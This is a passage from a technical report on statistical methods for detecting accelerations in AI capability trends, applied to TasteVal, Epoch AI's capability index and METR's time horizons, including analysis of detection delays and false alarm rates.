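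### Several breaks

Bai and Perron extended the supremum test to several breaks. An analyst first tests no break against one, then one against two, and so on until a test fails to reject. Boldea and Hall suggest running each test at the 1% significance level if the maximum is five breaks, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. The procedure returns the number of breaks, their dates and a slope for each segment.

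Economists test for multiple breaks in series with hundreds of observations, but doing so is rarely worthwhile in an AI series of about 20 record models. With 20 models and at least three in each stretch, there are 15 ways to place one break, 78 ways to place two and 165 ways to place three. Three breaks would require four lines, with eight parameters and three dates to estimate from 20 scores, and a line fitted to only three models leaves almost no data for judging its fit.

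Bai and Perron also proved that, for a single break, the estimated date stays within a fixed number of observations of the true date as the series grows, but the error does not shrink to zero. The models released close to the break determine the estimated date, so ten more years of data would not make it more precise.

Analysts often choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead of a sequence of tests:

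BIC = *N*·ln(RSS/*N*) + *k*·ln(*N*)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, and BIC selects the model with the lowest value. With the date counted as a parameter, the values for the invented series are 7.0 for one straight line, 7.4 for the bent line and 3.0 for two separate lines. BIC therefore selects the false break, by a margin that many analysts would call positive evidence. The penalty for the date is ln(12), or about 2.5, which is too small to offset the advantage of picking the best of seven dates. If the analyst rules out the drop and compares only the straight line and the bent one, BIC correctly selects the straight line, but only narrowly.

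BIC also gives no false positive rate. An analyst can estimate one with the same bootstrap by counting how often BIC selects a break in artificial series that have none.

### A probability for every date

A Bayesian changepoint model returns a whole distribution over dates instead of a single best one. The analyst assigns a prior probability to each date, and the model updates it according to how well two lines with a break there fit the scores. With equal priors for the dates and no prior preference for any slope, the probability of a date *T* depends mainly on

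RSS_two(*T*)^(−(*N* − 4)/2)

with a small adjustment for how *T* divides the models. In the invented series, the date after model 7 gets 62%. The dates after models 6 and 9 get 12% each, the date after model 8 gets 8%, and the other three share the remaining 7%.

These probabilities show the uncertainty about the date better than a single estimate does, but they assume that a break occurred. To allow for the possibility of no break, the analyst has to specify how likely a break was before seeing the data and how large a change of slope to expect. If we use BIC's penalty as a rough stand-in for the expected size of the change, a prior probability of 50% for a break becomes 81%, and a prior of 10% becomes 32%. Hundreds of observations would outweigh this difference in priors, but with only twelve the conclusion depends on the prior. AI capability trends have had too few well-established breaks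 to show which prior is right.

### TasteVal's break in December 2025

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) apply these methods to real AI data in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste.

The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes the experiments to run. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each run gets one graphics processor (GPU), with 40 hours of computing time on it and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task. They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

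Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

If experts need 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10 hours, the multiplier is 2. Each model made six attempts at each task, and the average multipliers range from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 models that were at the frontier at release. They computed the Chow *F* at every release date with at least three models on each side and compared the maximum with the maxima from 3,000 artificial series without a break. The largest *F* was 26.5 (*p* < 0.001), at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Two lines explain 96% of the variation, compared with 82% for one line. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and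 every 3.0 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

The change is large enough to see in the raw numbers. Between June 2023 and November 2025, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5, two doublings in 29 months. It rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, about three doublings in nine months.

The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. To estimate the uncertainty, Jaffe and Sherburn drew new sets of tasks at random from the eight, then new sets of runs within each task. They did this 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, including the search for the date, on each draw. The estimated date was December 2025 in 48% of the draws, the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and the release of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.5 in most of the rest.

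Fixing the break at GPT-5.2 would have given an interval for the doubling time of 2.3 to 4.8 months instead of 1.7 to 5.0. With a fixed date, the draws differ only in how steeply the same 11 models climb, while a new search in each draw also changes which models belong to the second line. A line that starts at GPT-5.4 leaves out GPT-5.2, which had a higher multiplier (0.28 against 0.21), so it climbs more steeply over a shorter period. That is probably why the lower end of the interval moved more than the upper end. Fixing the date makes the interval too narrow because it treats a choice made from the data as if it were known in advance.

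The finding held up when Jaffe and Sherburn changed the method. A continuous bent line gave a median doubling time of 2.5 months, compared with 2.7 in the standard analysis. The break passed the 5% threshold in at least 91% of draws under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%. But a gradual acceleration would produce similar results, so December 2025 may not mark any particular event. The interval also reflects only the choice of tasks and runs, not which models companies happened to release.

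The multiplier counts the GPU hours that experiments use but not the computing power the model uses to think about them. Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the new pace. If newer models think longer at their top settings, part of the acceleration comes from using more computing power.

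### The same runs without an acceleration

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured each model's final score, regardless of how much of the budget it took to reach. A weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. The final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8 months) and showed no significant break.

The search for a break in the final score again peaked at GPT-5.2, with an *F* of 7.2. If an analyst had picked that date in advance, the Chow test formula would give a *p* of 0.8%. The bootstrap, which accounts for the search, gives 12%, so ignoring the search would have made an inconclusive result look striking. The result does not rule out a modest change in the final score's pace, which a test on 17 models could easily miss.

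The two measures use the same runs, so the difference between them comes from how each converts results into a number.

| Models compared | Rise in final score | Rise in compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6-fold | 8.2-fold |

After the break, nearly the same proportional gain in the final score raised the multiplier almost five times as much as before. A likely reason is that progress within a run slows down. Suppose a run's score after *h* hours is *A* + *B*·ln(*h*). A model whose curve is higher by δ then reaches any given score in e^(δ/*B*) times fewer hours. Where the curve is flat, *B* is small, and a slightly better model saves many hours. Models close to expert level are compared with the flat part of the experts' curve, so steady gains in score can produce a rapidly growing multiplier.

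The choice of units matters here too. The final score measures the quality of the result from a fixed budget, while the multiplier measures how much computing a better researcher saves on experiments, which is what forecasters of AI research need. But someone told only that research taste now doubles every three months would not guess that the results themselves have improved at about the old rate.

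The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 since (*p* = 0.003). A faster rise in general capability alone would have moved models along the same line more quickly without bending it. The acceleration on TasteVal is therefore at least partly specific to this skill or to this way of measuring it.

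The break does not seem to be specific to one developer. It also appears among OpenAI's models alone, so it does not depend on the change in the mix of developers, which could in principle have created a break. Five of the six models before the break came from OpenAI, while six of the 11 after it came from Anthropic. The multiplier for OpenAI's models rose from 0.03 to 0.12 in the 26 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a doubling time of about 13 months. It then reached 1.60 with GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, a doubling time of about three and a half months. Moonshot's models, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out of the trend because they were not at the frontier, rose from 0.09 with Kimi K2.5 to 0.45 with Kimi K3. The results include no models from Google or xAI.

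## The speed-up of 2024 and the curves that fit it

TasteVal covers one specialised skill. In general capability, the best-documented break came in 2024, when frontier capability began to rise nearly twice as fast as before. Analysts roughly agree on the size of the break, but less on its date and shape. The shape matters most to forecasters, because a one-time jump, a steeper line and a curve that keeps steepening can all closely fit the same two years of scores but give very different forecasts.

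### How large, and when

When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores, it put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points. This is the best-known acceleration in the data, but its slope ratio of 1.95 is just below 2, the threshold at which they count an acceleration as detected.

They also fitted a straight line to the frontier up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year to see how wrong a forecaster would have been. The forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, because the first reasoning models appeared that month and every model that pushed the frontier forward after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

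Epoch AI did a similar analysis on the ECI, adding older models so that the series starts in December 2021. The series has 149 models, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a single bend in a continuous line and kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors. It then repeated the analysis on resampled data to get 90% intervals.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
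| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The two slope intervals don't overlap, so some acceleration is very likely. Its size is much less certain, because the ratio of the slopes could plausibly be 1.3, a modest change, or 3.1, an enormous one. Most of this uncertainty comes from the early years, which have few records and benchmark results. For example, the interval for GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, runs from 104 to 122.

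The bent line's BIC is 3.4 points better than the straight line's, which Epoch AI converts into a Bayes factor of 5.7. That is only moderate evidence, and BIC's penalty for fitting the break date is too small. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier. The better argument for a real break is that a different kind of measurement, METR's time horizon, also sped up. Epoch AI's fit to that series gives a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

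### METR's doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR updated the figures in January 2026, when it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the larger Time Horizon 1.1. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

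| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while 89 days multiplies it by 17. The rows overlap because the models since 2024 also count towards the two longer periods. Dividing 196 by 89 therefore understates the ratio between the slopes before and after a break at the start of 2024.

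The columns differ almost as much as some of the rows. For models since 2023, changing the task suite made progress look 26% faster. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The two columns also use slightly different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33. METR concludes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The full-period figure hardly changed, but only because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

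Horizon estimates for individual models are also imprecise, and METR (2026) reminded readers in a January post to take its error bars seriously. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace since 2024.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further and objects to drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples in the range of task lengths that mattered. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

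These objections weaken any exact doubling time more than they weaken the acceleration itself, since both suites show shorter doubling times in later periods.

### Eight curves for four measures

A search for a single bend will find one even if progress sped up in some other way. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI used item response theory to estimate the mathematics index from results on individual questions, and put it on the same scale as the ECI.

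In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope with the new class |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint, whichever BIC prefers | Changes once at most |
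| Log-augmented linear | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c*·ln *t*) | Keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*·e^(*ct*) | Eventually rises by a fixed percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

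Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its best fit to past scores, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It used a method called expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, predicted the later scores, and recorded the errors, then added one more observation and repeated this. The earliest cut-off for the ECI was June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cut-off, because a shorter period hardly tests a forecast and a longer one leaves too few cut-offs.

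Suppose that in one step of this procedure, the training window ends with GPT-5 in August 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, a line through all eleven overall records since GPT-4 rises 12.4 points a year, compared with 14.1 for a line through only the six reasoning records.

| Record after GPT-5 | Actual score | Predicted by one line for all records | Predicted by the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
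| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 158.5 | 162.1 |

Over the first six months, which cover the first four rows, the root mean square error is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line. The difference is small, and the single line was closer for GPT-5 Pro. Six months is often too short to tell the candidates apart. By June 2026, the single line is four points too low, while the reasoning line is off by less than half a point.

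Epoch AI added a stability check because of narrow wins like this. It dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in a daily series, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With fewer than 20 records, overtaking the winner in one trial is enough to join the set. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and does not present it as a formal test.

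### A jump and a steeper line

The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also did well on each individual measure, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate.

The September table allows a rough estimate of the level shift and the change in slope. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. This level shift equals about four months of progress at the new pace. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, so the steeper slope accounted for roughly three quarters of it.

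The jump may also explain why the breakpoint in the ECI comes five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Epoch AI's interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August 2024, also before o1-preview. If we extend the two lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A continuous bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher scores. A jump in September would therefore produce a breakpoint in roughly April, even if nothing had changed then.

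Yet progress may have sped up before September. The line for non-reasoning models rises only about 6 points a year because it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The nine records that followed, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, rise by nearly 11 points a year. Part of this faster rise could be a rebound after the year in which no model beat GPT-4. But the speed-up remains even if GPT-4 is left out, because scores on the older edition of the index rose only 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. If recent non-reasoning models were already improving by 11 points a year, reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast, rather than more than twice as fast.

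Nine models over one year are too few to settle this, and GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain. But the result is a reason not to attribute the whole speed-up to one invention. Epoch AI says the division between reasoning models and other models is not clear-cut. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power for each answer, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the initial training, and taught models to write out their reasoning. A model could have benefited from some of these changes without counting as a reasoning model.

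### What a hyperbola would mean

On an exponential curve, the pace is proportional to the height *y* − *a* that the index has already reached. On a hyperbola it is proportional to the square of that height:

pace = *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*)² = (*y* − *a*)²/*b*

Each time the remaining time until *t*₀ halves, the pace quadruples, and at *t*₀ the index becomes infinite. Epoch AI calls this curve a "singularity" model. On METR's measure, the doubling time would shrink to zero. No real system can do that, so a good hyperbolic fit would mean that progress was speeding up further progress and had yet to reach some limit. It would not make *t*₀ a reliable forecast.

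How soon we could tell such a curve from a steeper line depends on the curve's shape. Epoch AI's two slopes, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, describe periods with midpoints in February 2023 and February 2025. Curves of several shapes can match both slopes exactly but predict different gains.

| Shape | Gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (10 months) | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 13.0 | 15.5 |
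| Quadratic | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| Exponential pace | 17.3 | 27.4 |
| Hyperbola | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Actual | 12.5 | – |

The actual gain favours the straight line over the hyperbola in the table, which overshoots by six points, but it doesn't rule out other hyperbolas. The table's hyperbola becomes infinite in 2030, a date that depends almost entirely on the slope ratio. The same calculation gives 2027 with a ratio of 3.1, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and 2039 with a ratio of 1.3, the bottom. A hyperbola that won't become infinite until 2039 is nearly straight today.

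The same problem affects the gentler curves. Adding a *t*² term to the fit for the 13 reasoning records suggests that the pace has risen by 2.6 points a year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. That is consistent with both no change and the 3.6 from the quadratic in the table. Records scatter by more than a point around any smooth curve, and two years of them can exclude only the most extreme shapes. The choice of unit adds further doubt, since *General capability* argues that benchmarks depend on the models they measure.

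### Who sped up

The new pace first appeared at OpenAI, which had the only reasoning models in the ECI table in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Reasoning models then replaced other models at the frontier.

Only six developers have scores early enough to compare their pace before and after reasoning models arrived. The table shows how fast each one's best score to date rose, in points per year, using the September edition.

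| Developer | September 2023 to August 2024 | September 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Anthropic | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Google | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| Alibaba | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| Meta | 16.8 | 4.1 |
| Mistral | 17.1 | 7.8 |
| Median | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| Frontier | 4.1 | 20.0 |

The four developers that sped up all had a reasoning model as their best model by August 2025. Meta and Mistral, whose best models were still non-reasoning models, slowed down. We'd expect this pattern if a new method had sped up the developers that adopted it. Six developers are too few to prove this, though, and Meta and Mistral may have slowed down for other reasons.

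The median developer's pace rose by only a fifth, while the frontier's rose almost fivefold. Either comparison alone is misleading, because the first period falls in the long wait for a model to beat GPT-4, when the frontier barely moved and the followers climbed quickly towards it. In the second period, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba improved faster than before as they went past GPT-4's level, though they could have slowed down once they had caught up. The speed-up of 2024 was therefore narrow for a few months but fairly broad within a year, at least among developers that trained reasoning models.

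### WeirdML shows no break

The acceleration was less broad across skills. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted later scores better than any curve with an acceleration. Epoch AI had already adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks on which no model can reach 100%, so a simple ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain the lack of acceleration.

Epoch AI suggests the test's unusual rules could be responsible. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this setting, so gains elsewhere may not carry over. If that is right, the speed-up depends on what developers train for, which fits the fact that it is concentrated in mathematics and programming.

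The WeirdML scores cover only a short period before reasoning models, so a break could also have gone undetected. The result is consistent with an acceleration that didn't extend to this skill, or with one too small to detect. To tell which, Epoch AI would need a long series of scores on tasks whose answers are hard to check. It says it would like to add benchmarks from outside mathematics and programming.

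### The S-curve hypothesis

The arrival of reasoning models can also be a reason to expect a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a new technology typically improves fast at first and then levels off. On this view, the basic models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning will level off too unless another breakthrough replaces it.

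They made two projections from METR's data in February 2026. For the simpler one, they fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record models:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection point, where growth in minutes per year peaks, was 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. METR had tried a similar curve and found an inflection far in the future. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

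The second projection multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

*h* = γ₁ × *h*_base × (1 + γ₂ × *h*_reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In this version, the base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

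The first projection failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the record models around June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the projected ceiling was about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the sample, with an estimated horizon of almost five hours. The interval around that estimate included the ceiling, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was 12 hours. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for that model, just over seven hours, is twice the ceiling. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as the new task suite raised GPT-5's horizon, would still leave it below that lowest estimate.

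The second projection is harder to judge because it differs from METR's only after July 2026. The ECI frontier stalled that summer, but a new record had ended the stall by November. According to Faisal's second-hand account of METR's new suite, the best models now complete tasks that take people about a work week. A horizon that doubled every seven months from late 2025 would have reached about nine hours by November. If the account is right, the horizon exceeded both the flattening curve and the exponential that curve was meant to replace, although the change of suite makes this comparison imprecise.

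There were also grounds for doubt before the new results arrived. For a single S-curve, the growth rate in percentage terms is

d(ln *h*)/d*t* = δ₁ × (1 − σ(δ₁*t* + δ₂))

which falls from the start and never rises. A single S-curve therefore can't produce a shortening doubling time, which is what METR's data show for 2024. The curve fitted well because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. An error of five minutes hardly matters for a model with a horizon of two hours, but it nearly doubles the horizon of GPT-4. The fit thus depends mostly on the last few models, which had been rising in a nearly straight line.

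The two-curve model avoids this problem because its reasoning term switches on in September 2024. But that switch comes from the data, not from the theorem that Ge and colleagues prove about products of evenly spaced S-curves. In the theorem, the percentage growth rate only steps down as each technology matures, which explains a plateau but not the acceleration before it.

Ge and colleagues concede several of these points. They tested their curves on the same data they had fitted, used more parameters than METR, and compared models that minimise different kinds of error. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They have a case about fragility, since a few models at the end of a series can change its apparent shape. Their account of 2024 is also close to Epoch AI's: in both, a new method adds to an older one. The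 disagreement is about whether the new method will stop producing gains, which cannot be determined from scores recorded while it still does.

### Has the pace changed again?

The faster line continued until the summer of 2026. Epoch AI describes the frontier as advancing linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. This is lower than the 15.5 it had found for the period since April 2024, but the difference probably doesn't reflect a slowdown. The earlier estimate came from a continuous line, which the jump of September 2024 made steeper, while the later estimate starts after the jump.

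Splitting the period at GPT-5 leads to the same conclusion. The records set by reasoning models rise 14.1 points a year up to GPT-5, and at almost the same pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The later pace looks faster only if we count the Pro versions.

It is less clear whether the autumn scores fit the trend. If we extend the line of 14 points a year to mid-November 2026, it reaches about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record by then with 174, about six points above the line and five months ahead of it. That gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extended only about three points either way. A second model had also advanced, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

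However, Epoch AI switched to a new estimation method on 4 November, between the two sets of scores. If the new method spreads the scores more widely, the top ones will rise even if the models are no better than the old line predicts. Refitting the whole series since 2024 on the new scale could test this. METR's horizon also shows no clear sign of a further speed-up. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is somewhat longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January on its previous suite.

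## How soon an acceleration can be detected, and how often the alarm is false

Researchers can now check the 2024 break against two more years of scores, but to catch the next acceleration as it happens, they will have to judge whether progress has sped up without such later data. They may raise the alarm too late, or raise it when nothing has changed. Real AI data contain too few breaks to measure either risk, so Ho and colleagues measured both on artificial data, where they knew exactly when progress had sped up.

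### An artificial decade

The simulation has six steps:

1. Ho and colleagues spread 600 models at random over the years 2020 to 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises *N* times as fast. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or 1.2 ECI points, scatter the models around the line.
2. They add 30 benchmarks. Difficulty starts 0.5 units above the models' capability and rises at the models' old pace for the whole decade, so the benchmarks never accelerate.
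3. They choose what share of the models takes part in the acceleration.
4. They test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, using the usual S-curve to calculate its scores, and drop any score below 5% or above 95%.
5. They hide the true capabilities and difficulties and estimate them again from the scores alone.
6. They fit a line with one break to the frontier models and let the program choose the date. If the slope ratio passes a threshold, they count an acceleration as detected.

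The amount of data per model is realistic. Each simulated model takes seven or eight benchmarks, and the real dataset averages 7.4.

The description of the simulation is inconsistent in places. In the narrow case, 25% of models accelerate according to the main text and 10% according to the appendix. The speed-ups are two, four and eight times in the main text but 2.5 and five times in the appendix. The appendix also bases the simulated pace on the real frontier's 0.55 units a year, but its example values, 3.5 units in ten years, give 0.35 a year. The appendix's formula adds random errors only to models released before the break. The results below come from the main text. The code is public, so anyone can check which settings produced them.

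### Two to three months

At moderate noise, the detector finds a doubling two to three months after it starts, provided that all models accelerate. Ho and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Change in the simulation | Detection delay |
|---|---|
| Noise rises from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline | 4.1 times as long |
| All models accelerate instead of 25% | 27% shorter |
| Progress speeds up fourfold instead of twofold | Slightly shorter |

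The large effect of noise is what we would expect from fitting a slope. If *r* models a year scatter by σ around a line, the slope fitted to the first τ years after the break has a standard error of about

σ × √(12/(*r*τ³))

Suppose the pace rises by *c* points a year, and we want that rise to be at least twice its standard error. If we already know the old slope, we have to wait

τ = (48σ²/(*rc*²))^(1/3)

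Eight times as much noise makes the wait 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, very close to the simulated 4.1.

By the same formula, a fourfold acceleration should take half as long to find as a doubling, because it adds three times as much to the rate of progress. In the simulations, however, the two took about equally long to find, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. This may be because the benchmarks don't accelerate along with the models. Rapidly improving models soon score above 95% on most benchmarks, and step 4 discards those scores.

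### Why breadth matters so little here

The gap in detection time between broad and narrow accelerations is also small. If a doubling takes two and a half months to detect when every model accelerates, the 27% figure implies about three and a half months when only a quarter do.

This happens because the simulation picks the accelerating models at random and the detector uses only frontier models. Three months after a doubling, the fast models are on average 3.3 ECI points above the others, almost three times the scatter. After that, nearly every record comes from a fast model, so the slow ones drop out of the test.

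With 60 models a year and the scatter given above, we estimate that about 16 models a year set records before the break and about 25 after everyone's pace doubles. If only a random quarter accelerate, about 13 of the 15 fast models each year set records. Cutting the number of accelerating models by three quarters therefore only halves the number of fast models that set records, and by the formula, the wait for detection grows by about a quarter.

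A real narrow acceleration would probably look different, because the fast models would come from one developer. A developer that releases a better model every quarter supplies four data points a year instead of 13. Its models may also share a base model or a training method, which would make their errors correlated. The developer may also start behind, as in the earlier example with a 5-point gap, where a detector that uses only record scores detects nothing for the first four months.

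### Seven records a year

The simulation would produce 30 models in six months, which is a realistic number given that Epoch AI's table has 41 from the first half of 2026. But the simulated models all lie close to one line, so any of them could set a record. In Epoch AI's table, the median model of early 2026 was 13 points below the best.

Real records are much rarer as a result. In the July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table, the record rose on only seven dates in the twelve months to June 2026. The formula shows what this does to the wait, assuming that real scores scatter by 2 points:

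| Case | Scatter, points | Records a year | Extra pace, points a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all models accelerate | 1.2 | 25 | 13 | 3 months |
| Simulation, a quarter accelerate | 1.2 | 13 | 13 | 4 months |
| Real frontier | 2 | 7 | 15 | 6 months |
| One developer already in the lead | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7 months |

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that models are evenly spaced and their errors are independent. For the developer that starts 5 points behind, the wait is closer to a year. Two to three months is therefore a best case, and half a year is a more realistic delay for a doubling at the real frontier.

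### Nearly four false alarms in ten

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on artificial data without any acceleration. It still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They conclude that the detector is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further, but that its alarms are not definitive on their own. In its summary of the paper for general readers, Epoch AI says the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but leaves out the false positive rate.

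The false alarm rate is so high partly because the detector compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold and ignores how uncertain the ratio is. Suppose the simulated frontier rises 13 points a year with no break, and the detector tests for a break three months before the end of the data. At 16 records a year, the final segment contains only four models, and its slope has a standard error of about 8 points a year. This slope has a 6% chance of being more than double the earlier one by luck alone. The detector also tests many other dates, which further raises the chance of a false alarm.

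With a final segment of six months, the standard error falls to about 3 points a year and a false doubling becomes very unlikely. If the noise is four times as high, the chance of a false doubling is 13% even with a six-month segment. A minimum segment length would therefore remove many false alarms, but the detector could not raise an alarm until the final segment reached that length.

On real data, Ho and colleagues require a slope ratio of at least 2, which the 2024 speed-up narrowly missed. If they used the same threshold in the simulations, a true doubling would pass only about half the time, even with unlimited data, because the estimates would fall above and below 2 equally often. Detecting a doubling quickly would then depend partly on the same random variation that causes false alarms.

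### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is real depends partly on how common accelerations are. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. This would mean as much progress in some two-year period as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

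The survey measured progress in effective compute, the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. It was a small pilot and asked about a larger change than a doubling, so it gives only a rough idea of the right starting probability. Suppose the chance of an acceleration in the period we are watching is 10%. Assume the detector catches 90% of real accelerations, and use the average false positive rate of 38%.

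Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 contain an acceleration and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 900 contain none, but the detector flags 342 of those too. The chance that an alarm is real is

90 / (90 + 342) = 21%

An alarm roughly doubles the probability of an acceleration, from 10% to about 20%, so the alarm is still probably false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to under 2%. The detector gives no alarm in 10 of the periods with an acceleration and 558 of those without. However, the absence of an alarm can't rule out an acceleration that began in the last few months.

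The result depends heavily on both the starting probability and the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 38% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 14% | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| 5% | 49% | 67% | 82% |

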